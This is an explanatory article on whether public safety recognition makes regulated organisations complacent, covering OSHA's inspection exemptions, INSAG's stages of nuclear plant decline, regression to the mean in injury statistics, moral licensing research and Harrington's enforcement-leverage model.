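# Complacency after public recognition of safety performance in regulated industries

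## What counts as complacency after recognition, and how could it be detected?

Complacency after recognition is a loss of vigilance at an organisation that others have publicly praised for its safety. Regulators and safety engineers have worried about it for decades, above all in industries where an explosion or a reactor accident can follow years without one. It matters in practice because some regulators reward a good record with fewer inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, says its own scheme lets inspectors spend more time on more dangerous sites, but if praise makes organisations careless, such schemes reduce inspections where they have become more necessary. The evidence comes from factories, nuclear plants, oil rigs, nursing homes and schools, and the question has recently come to apply to developers of artificial intelligence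 (AI), whom outside groups now rank on safety.

Recognition is any public statement by a regulator, industry body or independent rater that an organisation performs well on safety, such as a trade association's award to a drilling contractor for a year without injuries. Good-performer status is recognition that carries a regulatory benefit, usually fewer inspections. For example, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs exempt approved worksites from programmed inspections (routine ones made on a schedule or at random) for as long as they keep the status. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint can still prompt an inspection. Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, for some years gave a similar exemption to schools it rated outstanding.

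Complacency is reduced vigilance caused by the belief that safety is already assured. Sources from aviation and nuclear power both attribute it to what people assume. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the American Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2012) describes the opposite, a "questioning attitude", which it lists among the traits of a good safety culture. Staff with this attitude avoid complacency and keep challenging existing conditions to find discrepancies.

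To detect complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking the hazard warrants and a record of how much checking people did. An accident does not prove that anyone was complacent, and calling a crew complacent because it missed a fault only gives the miss another name. Checking less is also not always a mistake. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, people become complacent about an automated system when manual tasks compete with it for their attention, and that may be a sensible way to divide their attention if the system hardly ever fails.

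Psychologists have also tried to measure the belief itself. Gawron describes a 20-item questionnaire about confidence in automation and reliance on it. In a later experiment with 40 students, those who scored above the median did worse at monitoring an automated system for failures. The study was small and concerned trust in machines rather than pride in an award, but it shows that researchers can measure an assumption of safety separately from the lapse that may follow.

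### Belief, payoff and inspection

Suppose a chemical plant gains good-performer status in January, and by December its relief valves, which let out pressure before a vessel bursts, are in worse condition. This is complacency if the maintenance manager let the checks slip because the regulator had just certified the plant as exemplary and she assumed the valves were fine. It is an incentive effect if she knew the valves needed attention but spent the money elsewhere because she expected no inspector for three years. An incentive effect is a reduction in effort because a recognised organisation runs less risk of detection or punishment, whatever it believes about its own safety. Or she may have changed nothing, and the valves got worse because an inspector no longer comes to point out the few corroded ones her staff had always overlooked.

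Recognition can change what people believe, what the organisation gains from effort, and how often anyone inspects it. Only the change in belief produces complacency in the strict sense. Each change also needs a different remedy. Fresh evidence of danger might rouse a manager who thinks her valves are sound, but it would not affect one who is counting on not being inspected. That manager needs a credible threat of a surprise inspection. Where staff miss problems, someone has to visit and inspect the site.

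Recognition can also raise the payoff from effort. A plant that advertises its award or values its freedom from inspection has something to lose, so it might become more careful. Payoff and inspection also overlap, because fewer visits mean both a lower chance of punishment and fewer hazards found. Good-performer status may bring all of these changes at once, which is much of the reason the research is difficult.

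The nuclear industry has the most explicit account of how an organisation's belief in its own safety might go wrong. *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five stages of decline. The first is over-confidence, which the group attributes partly to good past performance and praise from independent evaluations. In the second, complacency, minor events begin to occur, the plant does too little to understand them, and improvement programmes fall behind. In the third, denial, management treats more serious events as isolated cases and rejects the findings of its own auditors. In the fourth, danger, managers also dismiss regulators and other outside critics, and the plant's internal overseers are often afraid to report bad news. In the fifth, collapse, everybody can see the problems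 and management usually has to be replaced.

The sequence, which begins with praise, is plausible. But it describes plants that declined, so it doesn't show how many others received a glowing review, kept checking, and had no decline to write about.

### What to measure

Researchers can rarely observe vigilance directly, so they look at its results, most often injuries. The standard American measure is the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of work injuries and illnesses that meet OSHA's recording rules per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rate ignores severity, so a cut finger that needs stitches counts the same as a death.

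Everyday injury rates can be a poor guide to process safety, the prevention of rare disasters such as explosions and core damage. A refinery can reduce falls and hand cuts for years while its pipework corrodes. It is uncertain whether injury rates even track individual deaths. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and found no discernible association between recordable injuries and fatalities. However, *Safety Metrics*, an article in the trade publication SHP, cites mining research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health that used a very large dataset and found that traditional injury measures can predict later levels of fatal events. These findings may well be compatible, since a weak association can be undetectable in the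 records of ten firms but detectable across a whole industry. Both concern deaths in construction and mining, which are mostly a different problem from disasters such as core damage.

Injury rates are lagging indicators, which count harm already done. Leading indicators, commonly overdue maintenance, measure the conditions and work on which future safety depends. For a maintenance department, the IAEA group also suggests tracking control-room instruments out of service, improvised departures from procedure, repairs that staff have to redo, and training completed late. It concedes that leading indicators are harder to develop and to measure objectively. There is little alternative for process safety, however, because a site may go decades without a process-safety accident and then have one.

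### How luck imitates complacency

Organisations picked for an unusually good result tend to do less well next time because part of that result was luck. This effect, called regression to the mean, can occur without anyone changing their behaviour, and in performance data it looks just like complacency.

Take a thousand sites, all equally safe. Each expects 3 injuries a year, and the injuries happen independently of one another, so the yearly count at a site follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. The chance that a site records k injuries is

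P(k) = e^(−3) × 3^k / k!

and the chance that it records none is e^(−3), or 0.0498. About 50 of the thousand sites will therefore have a year without injuries. Give those 50 an award. Next year they average 3 injuries each, like everybody else, because nothing but luck had set them apart. Anyone who compares the two years will see 50 prize-winning sites go from no injuries at all to about 150. Vigilance has not changed in the slightest.

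Real sites are not equally safe, so let their true rates vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with shape 6 and rate 2. The mean true rate is 6/2 = 3, as before, and nearly all sites now have a true rate somewhere between 1 and 6. Road-safety researchers often make the same assumption: in the empirical Bayes method, as *The sensitivity of estimates of regression to the mean* describes it, each site's count is Poisson around an unknown true mean and the true means follow a gamma distribution. The chance that a site picked at random records no injuries is now

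(2 / (2 + 1))^6 = (2/3)^6 ≈ 0.088

so about 88 sites win the award. By Bayes' theorem, the true rates of sites that recorded x injuries follow another gamma distribution, with shape 6 + x and rate 3, and their average is (6 + x)/3. For the winners x is zero and the average is 2.

| Injuries this year | Sites out of 1,000 | Average next year, vigilance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 176 | 2.3 |
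| 2 | 205 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 182 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 137 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 91 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 56 | 4.0 |

The winners really are better, averaging 2 injuries the next year against about 3.1 at the other 912 sites. Their performance still appears to decline, because their injuries rise from 0 to 2, while the sites with six injuries improve to 4 without anyone doing anything. Highway engineers know this kind of improvement well, because they tend to pick the worst roads for treatment and then see accidents fall. FHWA's *The Application of an Improved Accident Analysis Method for Highway Safety Evaluations* lists failure to allow for it among the common pitfalls. A regulator who punished the worst sites and praised the best would conclude from these figures that punishment works and praise backfires.

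A longer record helps only somewhat. If the award requires three clean years, only about 4 of the thousand sites win it, but their true average is still 1.2 injuries a year, so they too will seem to become less safe after winning.

The regulator can't observe sites' true injury rates, but it can still estimate how many injuries to expect next year at the sites that had none this year. If each site's count is Poisson, that number equals this year's total injuries at the sites that had exactly one. In the example, 176 sites had one injury each, so the 88 sites with none would be expected to have 176 injuries next year, an average of two per site. A test for complacency would compare the winners' injuries next year with that average, not with zero.

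Even with the right baseline, the test can detect only large changes. The 88 winners should have about 176 injuries between them next year, but chance alone would put the total between roughly 146 and 206 in nineteen years out of twenty. If every winner became 10 percent more dangerous, the extra 18 injuries would be too few to distinguish from chance. Changes in process safety are far harder to detect. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major explosion each year, the 88 winners can expect one about every eleven years, or about every six if complacency doubles the risk. Nobody could detect that difference within the working life of the officials who made the award.

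Real injury records may well be noisier than the example, in which a third of the variation between sites' counts reflects true differences in safety. Hallowell and colleagues call the injury rate 96 to 98 percent random because their best models for predicting firms' rates from past rates succeeded in only 2 to 4 percent of trials. One injury in 200,000 hours gives a rate of 1.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 5.66. They conclude that organisations that use the rate to evaluate performance are probably rewarding random variation. The problem is worst at small sites, since a single injury at a site with fewer than 100 workers moves the yearly rate by more than one point. GAO found that the share of sites this small in OSHA's scheme rose from 28 to 39 percent between 2003 and 2008.

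A plant still has reason to investigate when injuries rise after recognition. The IAEA group gives "a run of bad luck" as an example of what managers in denial say, but a statistician would say the same and may well be right. Over a year or two, it may be impossible to distinguish luck from complacency using injuries alone. Over a longer period, if the cause was luck, the winners' injury rates should fall back to their own long-run average and stay around it, whereas complacency should keep them above it or still rising. Leading indicators help sooner, because an unlucky series of injuries would not by itself create, for example, a three-month maintenance backlog.

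### Other false signs

A recognised site can seem to decline because the regulator has tightened the standard, even if the site works exactly as before. Loosening the standard can hide a real decline. OSHA loosened its injury-rate requirement in 2008. GAO found that a site's three-year average injury rate previously had to be below the latest average for its industry, but after the change the site could use any one of the three most recent industry averages for the comparison. Counting the sites that fell short of the requirement before and after 2008 would therefore partly measure the change in the rule.

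A plant may also get a new owner soon after an award, who cuts staff and brings in contractors. The IAEA group holds that such reorganisations can make a plant safer or less safe, depending largely on how managers plan them. If safety gets worse under the new owner, the timing of the award may be a coincidence. But the award may also be the reason the board thought the cuts were safe, in which case complacency is again a possible explanation. Only minutes or interviews would show whether the board reasoned this way.

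Better reporting makes a safety record look worse. The same IAEA group wants plants to encourage increased reporting of minor injuries and near misses, because these are often precursors of serious accidents. A recognised plant that persuades its staff to speak up will have more incidents on file and may be safer for it. But some employees at sites in OSHA's scheme told GAO that managers used the injury-rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries. GAO also found that the rates sites reported differed from those OSHA noted on its visits at 35 percent of the sampled sites for which it had data. One site had reported a rate of zero, while OSHA's figure was 1.7. If a site hides injuries to win an award and counts them honestly afterwards, its record will get worse even though the site has not become less safe.

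Inspecting only where there is concern can make safety appear to decline when it has not. Suppose 20 of 100 sites have a serious violation, so routine inspection of all 100 finds a violation rate of 20 percent. The regulator then exempts them all from routine inspection. Over the following year, complaints and accidents bring inspectors to ten sites, seven of which have a serious violation. The recorded rate rises from 20 to 70 percent, though no site has changed. Counting violations instead of rates would produce the opposite error, an apparent fall from 20 to 7.

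### What each research design can separate

Some employees told GAO they feared that sites would let their standards drop after the application and first on-site review. OSHA could not say whether they were right because it had never compared injury rates at its approved sites with those at similar sites outside the scheme.

A before-and-after comparison follows recognised organisations from the years before an award to the years after. It is the easiest design to carry out, but the least able to separate a change in vigilance from the effects of luck, new rules, new managers and new reporting habits. Correcting the baseline, as in the worked example, removes only the effect of luck.

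A better method is to compare recognised sites with matched controls, which are unrecognised sites of the same size, in the same industry and with the same past record. If 40 of the 88 clean sites apply for the award and 48 do not, both groups should rise back to about 2 injuries, and industry-wide changes should affect both alike. Poorly matched controls would bias the comparison. For example, sites with clean years in a more dangerous industry, where the average is 4 injuries (a gamma distribution with shape 8 and rate 2), would rise to 2.7, making the recognised sites look better than they should. A manager ambitious enough to seek an award may also differ from other managers in ways that no database records, and she may leave for a better job after winning it.

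Where a rating depends on a score, researchers can compare organisations just above the threshold with those just below. If the threshold is 90, a site that scores 90.1 is probably about as safe as one that scores 89.9, but only the first gets the rating. A later difference between the two groups is therefore good evidence of the rating's effect. This works only if sites cannot manipulate their scores to cross the threshold, and the result may not apply to organisations far above it. The score also needs to be finely graded. In the worked example, sites with no injuries get the rating and sites with one do not, and their true averages are 2 and 2.3 respectively. If complacency raised the winners' injury rate by a sixth, the two groups would have about the same rate and the comparison would show no effect.

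Matched controls and threshold comparisons both measure the combined effect of everything that came with the recognition. If the rating brings an exemption from inspection, a decline in safety performance might come from a change in belief, a change in payoff or the lack of inspections. A rating that carries no regulatory benefit gives better evidence about belief because inspection stays the same, although reputation still affects the payoff.

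A regulator can also inspect a random selection of recognised sites and later compare them with the rest. Because chance decided which sites were inspected, the difference between the groups shows the effect of inspection itself. Random selection also gives an unbiased estimate of conditions at recognised sites, because inspectors no longer go only where something has gone wrong. If sites know the odds of inspection, the threat of a visit can change behaviour even at sites that are never inspected. Comparing inspected and uninspected sites would miss this effect, so a researcher would need to vary the odds at random to measure it.

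To isolate complacency, a researcher would have to keep inspections and penalties the same for praised and unpraised sites, and ideally choose at random which deserving sites are praised and when. The researcher would also count overdue maintenance and ask managers, before and after the praise, how safe they think their site is. Random inspections alone are not enough because they don't measure what people believe.

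## Why might praise make an organisation less vigilant?

The most direct claim that praise can start a decline comes from the nuclear industry. The IAEA's advisory group, INSAG, names "praise from independent evaluations" as a cause of over-confidence, the first of its five stages of decline, along with good past performance and unjustified self-satisfaction. INSAG lists no outward signs of over-confidence, so this stage would be very hard to detect from a plant's records. Signs first appear in the second stage, complacency, when the plant's oversight bodies start to weaken. In the、third stage, denial, the plant also searches less thoroughly for the root causes of events. It becomes less and less able to find out what is wrong with it as the decline continues through danger to collapse. By then, the regulator has to carry out special evaluations, and the plant usually needs a major and costly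 recovery programme.

INSAG wants managers to recognise the decline after the first two stages, and early in denial at the latest. They have little time to do so, because the early signs are ambiguous and clear ones often come too late. As a rough check, INSAG lists conditions that plants with serious problems often shared. These include poor housekeeping, a rising rate of human error and a "good news" culture that helps keep top managers unaware of the main deficiencies. Even the best plants have a few of these weaknesses, but having more than a few suggests a significant decline.

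The five stages are expert judgement based on cases, not a measured effect. INSAG's annex describes two reviews from 1997, one of which fits the later stages well. The national regulator had warned a plant about declining performance a year earlier, and its review team then found that self-assessment, root-cause analysis and corrective action were generally ineffective. The team thought the plant had avoided more serious problems mainly because its design was robust, it was fairly new and the decline had not lasted long. The annex doesn't mention whether anyone had praised either organisation beforehand, so the cases support the middle of the sequence better than its first stage.

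Practitioners hold similar views. Ken Ellis, writing as managing director of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, calls complacency "a big problem in successful plants", where a good record makes people feel invulnerable and standards slip. He thinks standards are already slipping when staff say the reactor has too many safety systems to break down. This is informed opinion, but it doesn't explain why praise in particular would do harm.

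### How much a good record can teach

Praise might make managers more confident than the evidence allows. Suppose a manager thinks her plant is equally likely to have a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a major explosion each year. Ten years then pass without one. The probability of ten such years is 0.999^10, or 0.990, if the plant is the safer kind, and 0.99^10, or 0.904, if it is the more dangerous kind. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is the dangerous kind is now

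0.904 / (0.904 + 0.990) ≈ 0.48

so ten clean years have lowered it only from 50 to 48 percent.

A trade association now gives the plant an award for those ten years. The award rests on the same record, so it should not change her estimate. If she mistakenly counts the ten years twice, the probability falls to about 45 percent, which is a small error. She would make a much larger error if she assumed that the judges had examined the relief valves when they had only read the accident log. A thorough inspection would justify some extra confidence, and a manager who relaxed a little after one would not necessarily be complacent.

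Real records also contain events that people can interpret in two ways. If a valve leaks but the backup holds, managers can take this as proof that the plant's defences work or as a warning that a valve failed. Praise may encourage the first interpretation. Researchers have tried to use data to determine whether organisations learn less from apparent success.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from success and failure. The industry suits such a study because its failures are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). Their model used separate counts of an organisation's past successes and failures to predict whether a launch would fail. They found that organisations learned more effectively from failures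 than from successes, and lost the knowledge gained from success more quickly.

One likely reason is that people investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a special commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

The statistics behind the launch study may be unreliable, though. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists it among several studies that use similar models, and shows that the standard version of such a model detects learning where there is none. The test used simulated series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. Yet the model's estimates typically implied that past failures made the next attempt safer and past successes made it more dangerous, and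 these effects were statistically significant far more often than they should have been.

The error comes from how the model counts. Each stretch of a rocket's history with the same number of past failures, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes ended by one failure. Failures therefore always seem to follow a build-up of successes, even if they occur at random. Because the overall failure rate isn't rising, the model's estimates must then show past failures reducing the risk. The model can thus produce apparent evidence of complacency from chance alone.

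The same paper examined American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. In random data made to resemble transplant centres' records, but with no learning in it, each past death within a day of surgery appeared to cut the next patient's risk of such a death by 0.35 percentage points. In the real records the apparent cut was smaller, at 0.17 points. A sounder test was whether the outcome of one transplant predicted the outcome of the next at the same centre. After a death within a day, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, against an average risk of around 1 percent. The estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that the centres learned from failure.

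The paper does not claim to refute the launch study, whose control variables may have reduced the problem. People may also learn more from a rocket failure than from a patient's death, which sometimes no surgeon could have prevented. But failure doesn't guarantee learning. INSAG describes a plant where an oil cooler on a diesel generator leaked. A neighbouring power station had already had the same fault and had told the plant that only a stainless-steel cooler would fix it. The plant still fitted new tubes made of the original material, and they soon failed again.

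Even if organisations learn little from success, as Madsen and Desai argue, they don't necessarily become less vigilant. A plant that learns nothing in a good year can still check its valves as often as before. Its performance would decline only if its knowledge faded and no failure renewed it. The launch study is about success, so it can't show what praise adds.

### Permission to do worse

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people to allow themselves worse conduct after doing, or being credited with, something good. It differs from complacency because a manager who skips a valve check through moral licensing knows she should do the check but feels that her good record entitles her to a lapse.

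The early evidence for moral licensing looked strong. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31. On average, people who had a moral licence behaved about a third of a standard deviation worse than people in the control groups. If behaviour in both groups is normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with a licence would behave worse than a randomly chosen person without one in about 59 of 100 pairings, compared with 50 if there were no licensing effect.

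Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies and corrected for this bias in two ways. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so selective publication makes published small studies show larger effects than published large ones. The first method uses this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave d = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second estimates how likely researchers were to publish non-significant results and adjusts for the missing ones, and gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

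Direct replications have also given little support to moral licensing. An earlier experiment had found that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity and cooperated less. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, in *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect*, repeated it with 105, 150 and 940 participants and did not confirm the result in any attempt. Kuper and Bott also describe a project with 3,134 participants that did find licensing, but the effect was small (d = 0.15). Xiao and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication of a well-known experiment on hiring preferences. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled the recommendation of their paper *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

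One explanation for the conflicting results is that licensing depends on whether anyone is watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether participants were observed. They measured effect sizes with Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples.

| Condition | Effects | Participants | Licensing effect (g) | After correction for publication bias |
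|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Someone explicitly watching | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the analysis, covered 111 experiments and found a similar difference, with effects of 0.61 for observed participants and 0.14 for unobserved ones. Their explanation is that keeping a good reputation is easier than earning one, so people who have impressed an observer can behave slightly worse without losing theirs. This would also explain why many online replications failed, since most of their participants were unobserved.

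The result for observed people comes from only 546 participants, and its corrected estimate has a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.79. The original experimenters didn't vary observation to test this theory, so the studies with observed and unobserved participants may also differ in other ways.

In the experiments that found a large licensing effect, somebody generally saw the worse behaviour as well as the good. When nobody was watching, the effect almost disappeared. Recognition gives a plant an audience, but that audience does not see a skipped valve check on a night shift, so it may not make licensing more likely. Rotella and colleagues left out studies in which people drew a licence from someone else's good deed, which is roughly the position of a mechanic whose employer wins an award for work done mostly by others. They compared studies of cooperation, the environment and discrimination,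 so it is uncertain whether any of this applies to safety work.

*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), a University of Chicago study described in Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, looked for licensing inside a firm. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people to transcribe text and told some of them that the firm supported a charity. This support increased the number of workers who shirked by about 24 percent. The employer's good deed seems to have licensed the workers' bad conduct, which is closer to the mechanic's position than most laboratory experiments are. Still, these were temporary workers who could shirk without endangering themselves or their colleagues, and they had heard about a donation, not received praise for their own care. The experiment makes licensing at a recognised plant more believable, but gives little indication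 of how large the effect would be.

### Awards that leave inspection unchanged

Awards to individuals help separate the effects of praise from those of lighter inspection, because a magazine prize or a mathematics medal doesn't exempt the winner from scrutiny. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate compared chief executives who won business-press awards with a matched group of similar executives who did not. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than before and worse than the matched executives' companies. The matched group is needed because awards tend to follow unusually good years, so some decline would be likely even if the award had no effect.

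The winners' pay rose, and they spent more time on outside activities such as sitting on other companies' boards and writing books. This looks more like distraction than complacency. A plant manager who wins a safety award may also be invited to speak at conferences, and she could then spend less time on site without believing it had become safer. The declines were largest at companies with weak corporate governance, which suggests a strong board can limit the damage. But the study measured commercial performance, and a company's profits can fall while its maintenance stays excellent.

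In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize for mathematicians under 40, with other contenders. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less, partly because they began to work on unfamiliar topics, where papers take longer to produce.

A Fields medallist who takes up a new field has not become careless, and mathematics may gain from the move. The equivalent at a chemical plant would be managers who treat safety as a solved problem and turn to a new product line, which would be more worrying because valves still corrode. A plant also usually has to keep earning its rating, whereas a mathematician past the age limit cannot win the medal again, so the drop in output after the medal may exaggerate what would happen under a rating that expires.

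Together, these studies make it plausible that public praise alone can change how successful people spend their time. They don't show that praise makes people underestimate danger. They also don't cover teams, and a recognised plant has operators and engineers who may keep checking even when their manager is distracted.

### Reasons praise might make people more careful

Praise can also create a standard that people want to live up to. According to self-perception theory, which Kuper and Bott contrast with moral licensing, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and then act consistently with them. A maintenance crew that hears it has a reputation for never skipping a check may come to see skipping one as beneath its standards. Rotella and colleagues call this pattern moral consistency. When they pooled all their experiments and corrected for publication bias, the average effect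 was close to zero but slightly negative, the direction expected from consistency. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect licensing to outweigh consistency in general.

The effect of praise probably depends on what the crew is proud of. A crew that prides itself on finding faults has a reason to keep looking for them, but if it prides itself on a spotless record, each reported fault threatens that record. Pride could then discourage reporting, which would improve the figures while making the plant more dangerous. INSAG warns that rewards for having fewer accidents or fewer reported events can have this effect on reporting, and some employees in OSHA's scheme described the same problem to GAO.

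The effect of praise may also depend on how the organisation views safety. IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes three stages in the development of safety culture. At the first, an organisation treats safety as a set of outside rules. At the second, good safety performance becomes one of its goals, and at the third it believes that performance can always improve. An award would seem riskiest at the second stage, where it can look like proof that the organisation has reached its goal, and less risky at the third, where the organisation still sees room to improve. This inference from the scheme would be worth testing.

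Recognition also attracts attention. If a plant explodes soon after winning a safety prize, journalists may take more interest, and customers or recruits who came because of its reputation may leave. Rotella and colleagues cite research that people cooperate more when they can earn a good reputation, and that others prefer partners who have one. An organisation that benefits from its reputation in this way has more to lose from a lapse. But Rotella and colleagues also cite evidence that observers judge people with a good reputation less harshly, so a first lapse may harm a praised organisation less than an unknown one. Economists have built formal models of when a good reputation makes a firm more careful and when it lets the firm relax.

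Public attention has the most effect on things the public can see. Fear of embarrassing headlines may make managers keep a site tidy and respond quickly to a fire, while a growing backlog of valve tests goes unnoticed outside the plant. Reputational pressure to maintain process safety may therefore be weak until shortly before an accident, or until the accident itself.

### Chronic unease

Research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, recommends chronic unease, safety specialists' term for a lasting doubt that the hazards are under control, however good the record looks. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the official investigation board urged the industry to develop the attributes of such organisations. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, reports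 that the board singled out chronic unease and avoidance of complacency, along with attention to weak signals.

Weak signals are small anomalies that do no harm on their own, such as a messy storage area or a form filled in wrongly. Sugden traces the idea to Turner's 1978 theory that disasters follow a long build-up of conditions that people overlook or take for granted. Turner thought that people who noticed the signals could still miss the threat, through complacency, poor technical understanding or an inability to explain to others why the signals mattered.

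Chronic unease shifts the burden of proof. Ellis advises managers to demand proof that a system is safe enough to operate, rather than proof that it is unsafe enough to shut down. Suppose a pump vibrates slightly more than it did last month. An uneasy supervisor asks for evidence that it will last until the next planned shutdown, while a complacent one keeps it running until someone shows that it won't. An award for last year's safety record is not evidence of the pump's condition. Ellis also recommends seeking out dissenting opinions, and says he has been asking "What's the worst that could happen?" for more than 30 years.

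Unease suits this problem because it keeps people checking when nothing has gone wrong, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker. High-reliability research mainly covers organisations with excellent records, just as INSAG's account covers plants that declined. If equally uneasy organisations also had disasters, a study of the successful ones would miss them. A better test would measure unease at many similar sites and then follow them for years, tracking accidents and leading indicators such as overdue maintenance.

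Uneasy staff also need a way to decide which warnings deserve attention. INSAG describes a plant where operators silenced several alarms and then left them flashing for long periods. More than 50 alarms were lit in the radioactive waste control room, and the reviewers thought the number might explain the habit. They advised managers to insist on a proper response to each alarm and to keep reducing the number of distracting ones.

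## When does it pay a well-rated firm to relax?

Economists have modelled the incentive effect, in which firms make less effort because they are less likely to be caught or punished. Everyone in these models judges the danger correctly, so the models show how far safety could decline after recognition without complacency.

The best-known model is in Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). He wanted to explain why firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small, which economists now call the Harrington paradox (Coria and Zhang, 2015, *The Harrington Paradox Squared*). A firm that thinks only about the present should comply only when compliance costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. Firms in Harrington's model also consider the future, because what an inspector finds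 today affects how closely the regulator watches them afterwards.

### Two groups of firms

The regulator puts each firm in one of two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the good group and fines violators there lightly, while it inspects firms in the bad group often and fines violators heavily. In each period, a firm either complies, which costs money, or violates and pays a fine only if it is inspected.

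An inspector who finds a violation in the good group fines the firm and moves it to the bad group. A firm in the bad group can return only if an inspector finds it complying, and even then only with a certain probability. If it violates, it pays any fines and stays in the bad group. Membership in the good group is therefore a simple form of good-performer status.

A firm complies in both groups if compliance is very cheap and in neither if it is very expensive. At costs in between, its cheapest course is to violate in the good group and comply in the bad group to get back to the good one. Such a firm behaves worse when it has the better status, even though its managers and equipment are the same.

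The following example uses the numbers from a laboratory test of the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006). Amounts are in the experiment's own currency.

| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine if caught | 50 | 300 |
| Cost of complying each period | 200 | 200 |
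| Chance of changing group after an inspection | 1 if violating | 0.9 if complying |

The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a cost of 100 next period counts as 90 now. Let G be the total expected cost, from now on, for a firm that is in the good group and follows the mixed strategy of violating there and complying in the bad group. Let B be the same total for a firm that is now in the bad group. Then

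G = 0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × (0.8G + 0.2B)

B = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45G + 0.55B)

The 0.45 is the chance that an inspector comes (0.5) multiplied by the chance that a clean inspection gets the firm out (0.9). Solving the two equations gives G ≈ 599 and B ≈ 877. The other strategies cost more:

| Strategy | Expected cost from the good group | Expected cost from the bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in the good group, comply in the bad | 599 | 877 |
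| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A firm is about 277 worse off in the bad group than in the good group. For a firm in the good group, complying costs 200. Violating brings an expected fine of 10 and a 0.2 chance of starting the next period in the bad group, which is an expected loss of about 50 after discounting. The firm therefore saves about 140 by violating.

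In the bad group, the expected fine is 150 and compliance costs 200, so a firm that ignored the future would violate there too. But compliance also brings a 0.45 chance of returning to the good group, worth about 112 after discounting. That is more than the 50 the firm expects to save by violating, so it complies. The regulator gets this extra compliance, called enforcement leverage, because a firm's record today affects how it is treated later.

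A firm that follows the mixed strategy spends an average of 5 periods in the good group and then 2.2 in the bad. It violates about 69 percent of the time. That is a poor record, but a firm kept permanently under the bad group's rules would never comply, and the regulator would have to inspect it more often.

Leverage depends on how easily a firm can return to the good group. If a clean inspection returns it there with a probability of only 0.1, its average stay in the bad group rises to 20 periods. The mixed strategy then costs a firm starting in the good group 1,152, compared with 1,000 for never complying, so the firm stops trying to regain its good status. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives a general formula for the highest compliance cost at which a firm will still comply to return to the good group. With the numbers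 used here, that limit is 352.5 when the probability of return is 0.9, but only 172.5 when it is 0.1. The expected fine alone would secure compliance up to a cost of 150, so leverage raises the limit by 202.5 in the first case and 22.5 in the second.

However, an easy return gives a firm in the good group less reason to avoid losing its status, because the loss hurts the firm less. If the firm never complies, being in the bad group is 500 worse than being in the good group when the return chance is 0.1, compared with 277 when return is easier. In this example, neither difference is large enough to make the firm comply while it has the status.

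### What the threat of demotion cannot do

Friesen shows that if a regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, dividing firms into two groups gives it no advantage. A firm that would comply in both groups pays the same in each, so it loses nothing by being demoted, and only the expected fine in the good group can keep it compliant there. In this example the fine is 10, so a firm whose compliance costs 200 will violate in the good group even if an inspector comes every time. This is a serious limitation for process safety, where a regulator presumably wants every plant to test its relief valves all the time.

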